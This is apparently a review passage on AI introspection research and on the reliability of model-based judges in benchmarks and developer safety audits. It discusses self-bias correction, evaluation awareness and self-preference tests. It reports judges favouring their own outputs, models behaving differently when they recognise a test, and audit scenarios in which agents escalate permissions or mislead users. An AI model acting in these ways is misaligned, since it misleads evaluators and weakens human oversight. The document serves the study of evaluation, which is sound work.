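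The information was nevertheless present in the activations. Ferrara trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell the two kinds of run apart. It was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral 7B. At the later layers Ferrara checked, it made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, and it was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the test can detect a model that succeeds.

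Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. The evidence supports this for the models and changes tested, but the comparison with the probe is somewhat unfair because the probe learned from labelled examples and the ordinary models had none.

The precise figure of 0.5007 also comes from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. The test of all eight had 508 usable pairs, and some models often failed to give an answer that Ferrara's program could read. For six of the models, the random disturbances matched the targeted changes in size but not necessarily in effect. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of runs with a random disturbance, compared with 7% of runs with the targeted change and 5% of sham runs. It may have detected a stronger disruption, or the disruption may have made it more likely to say yes. Either way, its reports respond to some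 internal changes, which the headline result doesn't show.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence helped distinguish altered runs from sham runs, even though its yes-or-no answers didn't. When it answered that nothing had changed, its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered runs. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. An evaluator who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this difference.

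### An injected pain state

Models might be better at reporting a state that has a meaning and affects their behaviour. In a follow-up study from November 2026, Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a direction in the activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. (The name does not imply that the model feels pain.) Ferrara added this direction while Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B read a neutral task and wrote an answer. Each model then reported on the same transcript in two ways:

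- For the state report, it processed the transcript with the pain direction added again.
- For the text-only report, it processed the same transcript with no direction added.

Both reports used the same options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Any difference between the two reports must come from the internal state, because the words are identical.

Across all the injected directions, the two reports matched in 99.7% of trials for Llama, 100% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 98.7% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained not to deny having feelings. In most of the matching trials, both reports gave a default answer, usually that nothing had changed. Ferrara also counted trials in which only the state report named the right emotion. Of 108 combinations of model, emotion, strength and wording, 106 had no such trials and the other two had one each.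 The larger Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

A probe again detected a difference that the reports did not show, separating pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

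When the models reported on the transcript, the direction no longer acted on the words they were generating, which may have made the task harder. Ferrara therefore also kept the direction active during the question and the report. At about the strength that earlier researchers had used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. Other emotions had some effect on the reports. At a higher strength, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself, but in 7.5% of its judgements of a neutral passage written by someone else.

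The result also depends on how one builds the observer baseline. At the highest strength, the text-only reports named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials. But when unaltered models judged the same answers, presented as someone else's writing, they recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them. The text contained clues that the models did not use when asked about themselves. This stronger baseline further weakens the case for privileged access, because here an outside reader identified the state better than the affected model did.

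### What could reconcile the results

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. It is harder to determine which conditions matter.

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between Lindsey's results, which came from large commercial models, and Ferrara's, which came from small open ones. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) repeated concept injection with six open models that process images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept in 34.7% of trials, with three false alarms in 972 runs. When the researchers injected the same concepts but asked for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the concept word in only 3.3% of trials, so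 the injection was not simply making it say the word. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed no such effect. Gemma's success rate fell to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object instead of plain grey.

How accurately a model reports on itself depends heavily on the form of the question. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a prompt and asked the model where it was, with "none" as another option. Three small models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, against 10% for guessing among the positions. One was Llama-3.1-8B, which had failed both of Ferrara's tests. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best. Llama also wrongly reported a position in 37% of runs without an injection.

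Zou and colleagues also found a possible reason why a model can hold information that it doesn't report. Some attention heads (components that move information between words) influence whether the model reports a change, and others help select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried the position. If similar components keep the default answer in place in Ferrara's tests, a probe would detect information that the model fails to report.

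How well a model detects an injection also depends on the layer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked which one they had changed. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer, and 37.7% when they altered a slightly later one. A null result at one layer therefore doesn't show a general inability. Success may also be weak evidence of introspection, because a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Some disturbances leave traces so easy to detect that a model could report them without any broader access to its own computation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports this more modest interpretation, since the open models it tested detected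 that something was unusual more readily than they identified what it was.

Training on the reporting task most clearly improves self-reports. Binder's models, Ferrara's models and the models trained to explain their own computations all did much better than untrained versions. A model can therefore learn to report on itself, but the skill may be narrow. In Ferrara's pain study, models trained to report pain, fear, joy and three other directions named all six in every test. When tested on five new directions with the wording used in training, they gave the right name in at most 6% of trials. Qwen2.5-7B labelled sadness as pain every time. An evaluator who trained a model to report known states could get a confident but wrong label for a new one.

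The kind of state being reported probably matters just as much. A model can predict its own short answer using the same computation that would produce it, which gives it an advantage over an outsider. In training, it would rarely, if ever, have had to report an artificial change to its activations. Evaluators usually want a third kind of report, which gives the reason for an ordinary piece of behaviour.

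*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests this more practical kind of self-knowledge. In one case, 26 of Gemma-3-27B's 30 answers misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. After the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 did. Models trained to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour got better at it, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models relied on privileged access, and the improvement alone can't show that they did, because a different model trained on the same examples might have improved just as much. A developer who asks a model to assess its own conversations would therefore need to check whether another model, given the same transcripts, reaches equally accurate conclusions.

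## The case for measuring the judge by the same tests

A benchmark report usually gives detailed results for the contestants and little more than a name for the judge model. The case against this practice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A host model's verdicts depend partly on its own abilities and leanings.
2. Its verdicts on other systems don't reveal what those abilities and leanings are.
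3. Exempting the host from testing therefore hides them from everyone who relies on its verdicts.
4. Conclusion: the host should face the same items, scoring, controls and reporting as the systems it judges.

This is a reconstruction. Different researchers hold different parts of it, and some who accept the premises prefer another remedy.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that how well a model does a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, provides evidence that a judge's leanings, such as strictness, also affect its scores. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), yet the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the same essays.

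*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) supports the premise that a judge's verdicts on other systems don't reveal the judge's own properties. Statistics that need no correct labels describe the questions and the checklist. Learning about the judge itself requires correct labels or several phrasings of the prompt, because a score of 6 can come from a strict judge or from a poor answer.

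A model's exam results may not show how well it judges. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions and then marked the answers of three weaker models. With the correctness of the marked answer held fixed, the correlation between solving a question and marking it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. The researchers conclude that the two abilities are largely independent.

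That conclusion goes too far. Suppose a judge solves 60% of the questions and marks 75% of the answers correctly. A correlation of 0.28 would then mean that it marks 85% of answers correctly on questions it can solve and 60% on the others, which is a large difference. This fits the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges are much less reliable on questions they can't answer. Still, a judge's exam score doesn't predict how well it judges accurately enough to replace a test of judging.

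Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, come closest to both the premise about exemption and the conclusion. They object that standard practice merges the contributions of the contestant, the test items and the rater into one score, and they want models measured by the same methods in every role. *K-Bench* (2026) gives an example. Nine models carried out 178 real requests from users of an AI research service, and three judge models scored all 1,602 runs. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a contestant, so the study could measure whether it favored its own runs. Sol scored them 0.83 points higher than its scores for other models would predict, on a scale where the contestants' averages ranged from about 3.9 to 8.0.

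The conclusion also assumes that the same tests would bring out the abilities and leanings that matter. A model could answer every item correctly and still overrate itself when judging, so the judge needs two results, one for its own answers and one for its verdicts.

### What identical measurement requires

*Identical measurement* means testing the host with the same items, scoring, controls and reporting as the systems it judges. Ansari and colleagues come close to this in their study of medical answers. The eight contestants were also the judges, and they saw the answers unlabelled and in random order. In a second part of the study, the contestants played doctors talking to a simulated patient. A ninth model, Mistral Small 3.1, played every patient, so no contestant talked to a model from its own family. The bias appeared in this part too, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

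Hiding authorship is necessary but not enough. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study in which models grade one another, points out that an unnamed answer still carries its author's style.

Someone other than the host must score the host's answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, shows how easily an evaluation can break this rule. Eleven open models graded one another, and their published scores are the consensus of all eleven judges. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, graded themselves. Gemini has the highest score in the main table, 86.2% when it saw the whole image, compared with 72.9% for the best open model. The open judges' average scores differed by 32 percentage points, so lenient grading could account for Gemini's whole lead, though Gemini may well be the better model. Its leniency can't be estimated from these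 results because it graded no other model.

If the evaluator gives the models being tested matched wrong answers, checks their narration against a log, or compares their self-reports with an observer baseline, the same controls should also apply to the model that judges or narrates.

The evaluator then has to publish the results. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting judge scores that includes the direction and size of the judge's error, the full distribution of scores, and how many answers would pass at different thresholds. These figures should appear next to the host's own score as a contestant. They also need a date and the judge's exact version, because Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version of a judge shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

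### Where the conditions cannot be identical

A model that judges itself sometimes has access to information that no other model has. A coding agent assessing its own work may have hidden reasoning and a long conversation in its context, and a model reporting on its activations has a source that no other model can read. Giving a second model the transcript therefore doesn't ensure that both models take the same test.

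An evaluator can still separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of the judge by collecting three verdicts on the same work:

- the host's verdict with its full context
- the host's verdict in a new conversation, with only the material that an outsider can see
- another model's verdict on that same material

The difference between the host's two verdicts shows the effect of the private context, and the difference between the two judges' verdicts on the shared material shows the effect of changing the judge. An oracle label, if available, also shows whether the private context made the host more accurate or only more generous. Without one, the evaluator has to report the comparison as incomplete.

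### Three models that score one another

An evaluator can learn from having every judge take the test too. Suppose models A, B and C answer the same questions, and each scores all three sets of answers.

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| C | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Judge A ranks itself first, while the other two rank B first. A simple additive model splits each score into three parts:

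score = contestant's quality + judge's leniency + judge's self-bias

The self-bias term applies only when a judge scores its own answers. Leniency is relative to the average judge, so the three leniency values add up to zero.

The scores judges give to others are enough to work out quality and leniency. Judge C scores B 0.5 higher than A. C wrote neither set of answers, and its leniency affects both scores equally, so B's quality must be 0.5 higher than A's. By the same reasoning, judge B's scores show that A's quality is 1.0 higher than C's.

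Let q be A's quality. B's quality is then q + 0.5. Judge A gave B 7.5, so A's leniency is 7.0 − q. Judges B and C gave A 6.5 and 7.5, so their leniency values are 6.5 − q and 7.5 − q. The three values add up to 21 − 3q, which must be zero, so q is 7.0. The qualities of A, B and C are therefore 7.0, 7.5 and 6.0, and their leniency values are 0, −0.5 and +0.5.

Self-bias is the score a judge gave itself minus the score it should have given itself. Judge A should have given itself 7.0 but gave itself 8.0, so its self-bias is 1.0. Judge B should have given itself 7.5 − 0.5 = 7.0, and Judge C should have given itself 6.0 + 0.5 = 6.5. Both did, so their self-bias is zero.

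One score is left over to check the model, which correctly predicts that judge A will score B 1.5 higher than C. Real scores never fit this neatly, so researchers choose the values that leave the smallest errors. The method needs at least three language models, because with two the evaluator has four scores and five unknowns, and can find only the sum of the two self-biases.

"Quality" here is only an estimate from the judges' scores after leniency and self-bias are removed, so it includes any bias that all three judges share.

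### Leaving out the self-scores

The simplest alternative is to exclude each model's score for itself, as *Agents-as-Peers* does for its main ranking. This removes self-bias completely but creates a different error, which can be seen with the same three models.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in the additive model | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Average of all three scores | 7.33 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
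| Average without the self-score | 7.0 | 7.75 | 5.75 |

Without self-scores, A's average is now right, but B's is too high and C's is too low. B no longer receives a score from the strictest judge, itself, and C no longer receives one from the most lenient, also itself. With three judges, each contestant gains half a point for every point by which it is stricter than the average judge. The ranking is still correct here, but it wouldn't be if A were 0.75 points stricter than average and B 0.75 points more lenient. A would then average 7.375 and B 7.125, so A would rank first despite being the weaker model. Subtracting each judge's leniency before averaging removes the distortion.

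In *Composition, Not Conversation*, judges differed so much in leniency that the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of contestant. The average score each judge gave ranged from 40.4% to 72.0%, and the average each contestant received ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%. Even after adjustment for judge leniency and contestant strength, all eleven judges favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest contestant, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself by 12.9 points.

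The method subtracts averages that include the self-scores, so the self-bias distorts the correction. In the three-model example, it would give A a self-bias of 0.44 instead of 1.0, and give B and C 0.11 each, although they have none. With eleven judges the error is small, and the average of 2.6 should be about 2.9.

*K-Bench* shows how badly leaving out self-scores can work. These are the average scores for its two leading contestants.

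| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.40 | 7.90 |
| Score from Grok 4.5 | 8.15 | 8.01 |
| Score from Qwen3.8-Max | 8.29 | 8.20 |
| Average of all three | 7.61 | 8.04 |
| Average without Sol's score for itself | 7.61 | 8.11 |
| Average without Sol as a judge | 8.22 | 8.11 |

Sol was a strict judge, but less strict with itself than with the other contestants. On average, it scored the other eight about 1.0 point lower than its fellow judges did, and itself only 0.2 lower. The difference is the 0.83. Sol's score for itself was still lower than either of the other judges' scores for it, so leaving it out raises Sol's average. Opus's average still includes a score from Sol, so Sol's lead over Opus grows from 0.42 to 0.49. Removing all of Sol's scores as a judge puts Opus first.

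Correcting for leniency doesn't fully solve the problem either. Raising all of Sol's scores for others by its average strictness still leaves Sol ahead by about 0.15, because it marked Opus down by 1.82 points, more than it marked down any other contestant. The additive model has no term for a judge that is especially hard on one rival. Sol may be biased against Opus, or it may be penalising a fault that Opus really has. No person scored any of the runs, so we can't tell which from the data.

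The K-Bench researchers recommend excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. This is the best argument against the reconstructed case's conclusion, because it accepts the premises and avoids the conflict of interest. It is probably good advice for the published ranking, but it has two drawbacks. When the contestants are the strongest models available, the remaining judges are weaker than the systems they judge, which limits how much human labelling they can save. The advice also doesn't include measuring the neutral judges' abilities and leanings, and a judge from outside the ranking can still be related to a contestant.

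An evaluator can combine the two approaches by collecting each judge's scores for its own answers, publishing the estimated self-bias, and leaving those scores out of the ranking. The evaluator then still has the data to show what the exclusion removed.

### Estimating self-bias against human scores

The three-model example takes quality from the judges themselves. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, take it from people. Nine models of the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and all nine scored every answer on six dimensions, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained annotators scored the same answers, and their average served as the reference score S. The researchers then fitted this equation:

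judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ·(own answer) + λ·(same family) + η + ε

- α is a constant, δ is the judge's leniency, and η adjusts for the dimension.
- β is how strongly the judge's score rises with the human score.
- γ is the self-bias. "Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- λ is the family bias. "Same family" is 1 for answers by the judge's relatives, but not for its own.
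- ε is random error.

β is the main addition to the three-model example. A judge that uses only part of the scale might give each answer 4 points plus half its human score. If people gave B 7.5 and C 6.0, this judge would give them 7.75 and 7.0. People gave A 7.0, so the judge should give it 7.5. If the judge is A and gives itself 8.0, γ is the extra 0.5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, but they matter because average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was 0.02, about the size of the self-bias. All these models are now old, so the method is of more lasting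 interest than the figures.

The method's most important assumption is that the human scores measure quality well. Suppose a judge is perfectly fair and its own answers deserve 9 while the others deserve 7. If random errors in the human scores halve the estimated β, the equation attributes only one point of the two-point difference to quality and the other to self-bias. Noisy human scores therefore make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models biased against themselves. The annotators' scores were fairly noisy, with an average Krippendorff's α, which discounts chance agreement as Cohen's κ does, of 0.28. But all three annotators agreed 81% of the time, and α tends to be low when nearly all scores are high.

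The results partly fit this pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models and Llama 3 8B among the weakest. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit it. When the researchers removed the answers of the two weakest models, the estimates shrank slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant.

Another assumption is that judges and people share any other preferences, such as those about style. The equation has no term for how much judge models in general favor a contestant. If all nine judges favored GPT-4o's style more than people do, GPT-4o's share of that preference would count as self-bias. The researchers tested this indirectly by replacing the human scores with one model family's scores and leaving that family out of the rest of the analysis. The results were similar, which makes a preference shared by all judge models a less likely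 explanation. Controlling for length also changed almost nothing.

The equation assumes that a judge's scores rise linearly with human scores and that its self-bias is the same at every level of quality. Fitting curved relationships or using a model designed for ordered ratings led to much the same conclusions. If the assumptions hold and the new answers resemble the old ones, an evaluator can subtract γ and λ from a judge's future scores.

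### The same prompt may not be the same test

The same prompts can measure two models differently, because a prompt may suit one model's training and work poorly for another equally capable model. If the developer wrote the prompts while working with the host, the host may do better for that reason alone.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, calls the missing property *measurement invariance*. An item has it if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group that takes the test. *Position* (2025), which opposes giving AI systems tests designed for people, treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing scores between populations. A common model for an item is

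x = ν + λθ + ε

Here x is the result on the item, θ is the ability being tested, and ε is random error. The loading λ is how strongly ability affects the result, and the intercept ν is the expected result when θ is zero. (This λ is unrelated to the family bias above.) Strong invariance requires the same λ and ν in every group. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same λ. Suppose two models have the same ability, but one loses a point because it misreads the required answer format. Its ν is then one point lower, and the evaluator will mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

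Checking for this is hard because the standard method, *differential item functioning*, looks for items on which groups of equal ability get different results, which requires a fair way to match the groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that such matching is ill-defined for versions of a benchmark in different languages, because the language itself affects overall performance. Prompt wording creates the same difficulty. Bronder cites research in which switching between equivalent prompt formats changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and other research in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of models.

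Invariance can also fail for the scale on which a judge scores. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a *many-facet Rasch model*, which applies the idea of the three-model example to the odds of choosing one rating over the next lower one:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

In this formula, p_k is the probability of rating k, θ is the property being rated, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for rating k. The formula uses odds because a lenient judge can't add a point to an answer that already has full marks. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical model to people and language models that rate summaries.

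Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate social media comments for hatefulness. The models ordered the comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.916. But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in the wrong order, so a higher rating did not reliably mean a step up the scale. The models agreed closely with one another on violence (Krippendorff's α was 0.758), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

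This objection is sound, but it doesn't support exempting the host. A prompt that isn't the same test for the host and a contestant may not be the same test for two contestants either, which would put the whole ranking in doubt. The objection does show that "the same prompt" should mean the same set of several phrasings, chosen in advance by someone who didn't tune them on the host. If the host's lead disappears under some of the phrasings, the evaluator should report that. Sunkavalli's results suggest that the effect of rephrasing is hard to predict. When the grading instructions were paraphrased, the order of the judges from strict to lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

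### Who judges the judge

If a second model tests the host, that model needs testing too. The chain ends at a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a program's tests or the record kept by Bronder's game engine. If every check were another model's verdict, the chain would never end, which would be a serious problem.

Bronder's study includes a small example of the regress. A Claude Fable 5 model led the analysis and reported no errors in the narration for one set of trial games. A separate copy of the same model checked this and found that the lead had read only the first four of roughly twelve narrations per game set. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, so Bronder also had GLM-5.2 repeat the main counts. These checks weren't needed to decide whether a player's claim to have completed the quest was false, because the engine had already determined that.

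Judges of essays and advice ultimately have to be checked against human judgments. A small set is enough, because testing a judge takes far fewer items than the judge will grade. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, the share of wrong fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions. Calibration did not remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays, and averaging repeated scores from the same judge made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

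More judges can't replace this outside reference. The three K-Bench judges ranked the nine contestants almost identically (their agreement was 0.955, where 1 is perfect), yet Grok and Qwen scored two contestants above 8 and Sol scored none that high. A panel can show that a ranking depends little on the judge, but not which models are good enough. Human judgments are imperfect too. When a second person coded 28 of the players' final speeches in Bronder's study, the two coders agreed on 19. The regress objection is therefore right that open-ended evaluation has no final authority. Testing the judge is still useful, because a 219-point difference in strictness is far too large to attribute to the human scores.

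### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on personality questionnaires, in which models' answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as the questions accumulated. More capable models shifted further. A strong host would then recognise the test more often than a weak contestant, so the same conditions would affect them differently. The host might also judge carefully on items that look like an audit and carelessly elsewhere.

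A good remedy for verdicts is to let the host judge as usual, then draw a random sample of its verdicts and have people or a program check them. The host can't treat the audited cases differently, because the evaluator chooses them only after the host has given its verdicts. The host may still detect that it is working as a judge, but that is equally true of the verdicts that nobody checks.

The remedy applies only partly to the host's own answers as a contestant. K-Bench used real user requests, which should be harder to recognise as a test than invented exam questions, but a model might still behave differently in a benchmark than in ordinary use. That limits what any benchmark can show about the host or the contestants. Exempting the host would not make the contestants' results more trustworthy.

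## How developers use their own models to assess themselves

Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that AI developers rely on evaluations to decide whether a new model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should cover. Many of these evaluations use one of the developer's own models as the judge. In a general account of its safeguards, Anthropic writes that its models grade Claude's responses, with human review as an additional check.

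Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives much more detail. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the card appeared in April 2026. The table lists five of the evaluations that used judge models.

| What Anthropic evaluated | Judge | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in about 1,150 scenarios | A variant of Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview itself | Comparison of the two sets of results |
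| Behaviour in a smaller, public set of scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Judges from three developers |
| Adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave | Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier test for self-preference |
| Deliberate underperformance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A researcher read every transcript that scored above a threshold |
| Behaviour during training | Tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 | Researchers read summaries and related transcripts |

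### The behavioural audit

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit uses about 1,150 scenarios. An *investigator model* receives a description of a scenario, such as an attempt at misuse or an opportunity to deceive a user. It plays the user, supplies tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

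In earlier audits, Anthropic used a variant of an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own outputs favourably. But Mythos Preview was far better than older models at drawing out concerning behaviour, so Anthropic ran the audit twice. One run used a variant of Opus 4.6 as both investigator and judge, and the other used Mythos Preview for both roles. The published scores are averages of the two runs.

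Anthropic saw no indication that either model favoured itself. It also reported that no metric showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model in one run and significantly better in the other. This second finding is weak evidence against self-preference, because a judge can favour itself without reversing a result. Suppose the older judge gives both the new model and its predecessor 2.0 for deception, where lower is better, while the new model gives itself 1.6 and its predecessor 2.0. No result has reversed, but averaging the two judges' scores gives the new model 1.8 and its predecessor 2.0, a lead due entirely to self-preference.

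The investigator and the judge also both changed between the two runs. A better investigator draws out worse behaviour, which raises the scores, while a more lenient judge lowers them, so the two effects could cancel out. Separating them would require each judge to score the transcripts from both investigators. The transcripts already exist, so Anthropic would only need to run the extra judging.

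Both judges are also Claude models. A preference for Claude models in general would largely cancel out when Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, but it could make the whole family look safer than it is. The audit measures self-serving bias, or subtle favouritism towards the model itself or its developer, but a judge with the same bias might well overlook it.

A developer can avoid having a model judge itself if it already has a stronger one. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Mythos Preview, it used Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7. To judge its strongest model, a developer has to use a weaker model of its own, the model itself or a competitor's model. Using a competitor's model isn't always practical, because some audit sessions include copies of Anthropic's internal code, which Anthropic could hardly send to a competitor.

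A fair comparison also requires testing every model on the same items, chosen without favouring any of them, and Anthropic discloses two problems with its selection in the card. Some audit scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier version of Mythos Preview had behaved in concerning ways. A new model that misbehaved just as much, but in different situations, would look better than it should. Anthropic expects this bias to be small and mainly to favour Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate test of whether models invent missing files or tools, all the models answered the same prompts, but Anthropic had selected those prompts because Opus 4.6 tended to fail on them, which inflates that model's error rate.

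Anthropic withholds some of its scenarios because future models might learn them in training and recognise the test. This is a good reason, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the audit. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, partly makes up for this. It uses fewer scenarios and works with models from many developers. In the card's Petri results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the investigators, and three models from different developers scored each transcript. This comes closer than the main audit to measuring models in the same way, although it covered only six metrics and a significantly earlier version of Mythos Preview.

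### Whether the model knows it is in an audit

Models can also recognise the behavioural audit as a test, a problem that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises about the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For that card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed each audit transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or higher means the evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

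cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much of a good score is good behaviour under observation.

Anthropic has a method that could help measure the effect. When it suppressed Claude Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception rose moderately. The result is hard to interpret because suppressing one meaningless pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by about as much. Still, a rough estimate of this kind would be more informative than the 43% alone.

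### Telling the judge that Claude wrote it

The Mythos Preview card also reports a direct test for self-preference. The test has four steps:

1. A small Claude model of the Haiku class produces transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as escalating its own permissions or misleading the user.
2. The prompt tells the judge that either Claude or another frontier model produced the transcript.
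3. The judge scores how safe the agent's behaviour was.
4. Anthropic measures how much more lenient the scores are under the Claude label.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the prompt identified it as Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed it in three of the four test variants. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the score difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero.

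The design suits its purpose because the transcripts are the same under both labels. The comparison also detects a judge that only marks down other developers' models, as GPT-5.5 did in the experiments on authorship labels.

However, a judge can pass this test and still favour Claude. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not among the judges, so that the test would not measure whether a judge recognises its own work. As a result, the test can't detect favouritism that comes from such recognition or from familiar wording. It also can't detect shared errors, because if a judge and a tested model both treat a risky action as acceptable, the judge will pass it under either label.

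The average can also hide rare but serious failures. If the Claude label raised the scores of 2 transcripts in 100 by 5 points each, the average difference would be only 0.1 points, but those two transcripts could be the most important ones in a search for dangerous behaviour.

These limits affect how much the test can support. Opus 4.6 scored Mythos Preview and other Claude models on 15 dimensions of adherence to the constitution, using about 1,000 conversations per model. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit the judge's biases, but doesn't think this affects the results much, and refers to the earlier self-preference test of Opus 4.6. It adds that a model that reasons the way its grader does may receive favourable scores for unrelated reasons, which is a different bias that a label test doesn't measure.

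A more complete test would remove the labels and use transcripts by both Claude and other models. A Claude judge and an outside judge would score all of them, and the evaluator would calculate

family bias = (C₁ − O₁) − (C₂ − O₂)

The Claude judge's family bias can be estimated as (C1 − O1) − (C2 − O2), where C and O are the average scores from the Claude judge and the outside judge, 1 stands for Claude's transcripts, and 2 for the other models'. If the Claude judge gives 7.5 and 6.6 and the outside judge gives 7.0 and 6.5, the result is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points in Claude's favour. The outside judge should come from a developer with no model in the test, since its own family bias would otherwise add to the result. This method would miss errors common to all judge models, so people would have to check a sample.

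### Searching for rare behaviour

Developers also use judge models to search very large sets of transcripts for the few that people should read. The main risk in this use is that the judge misses one of them.

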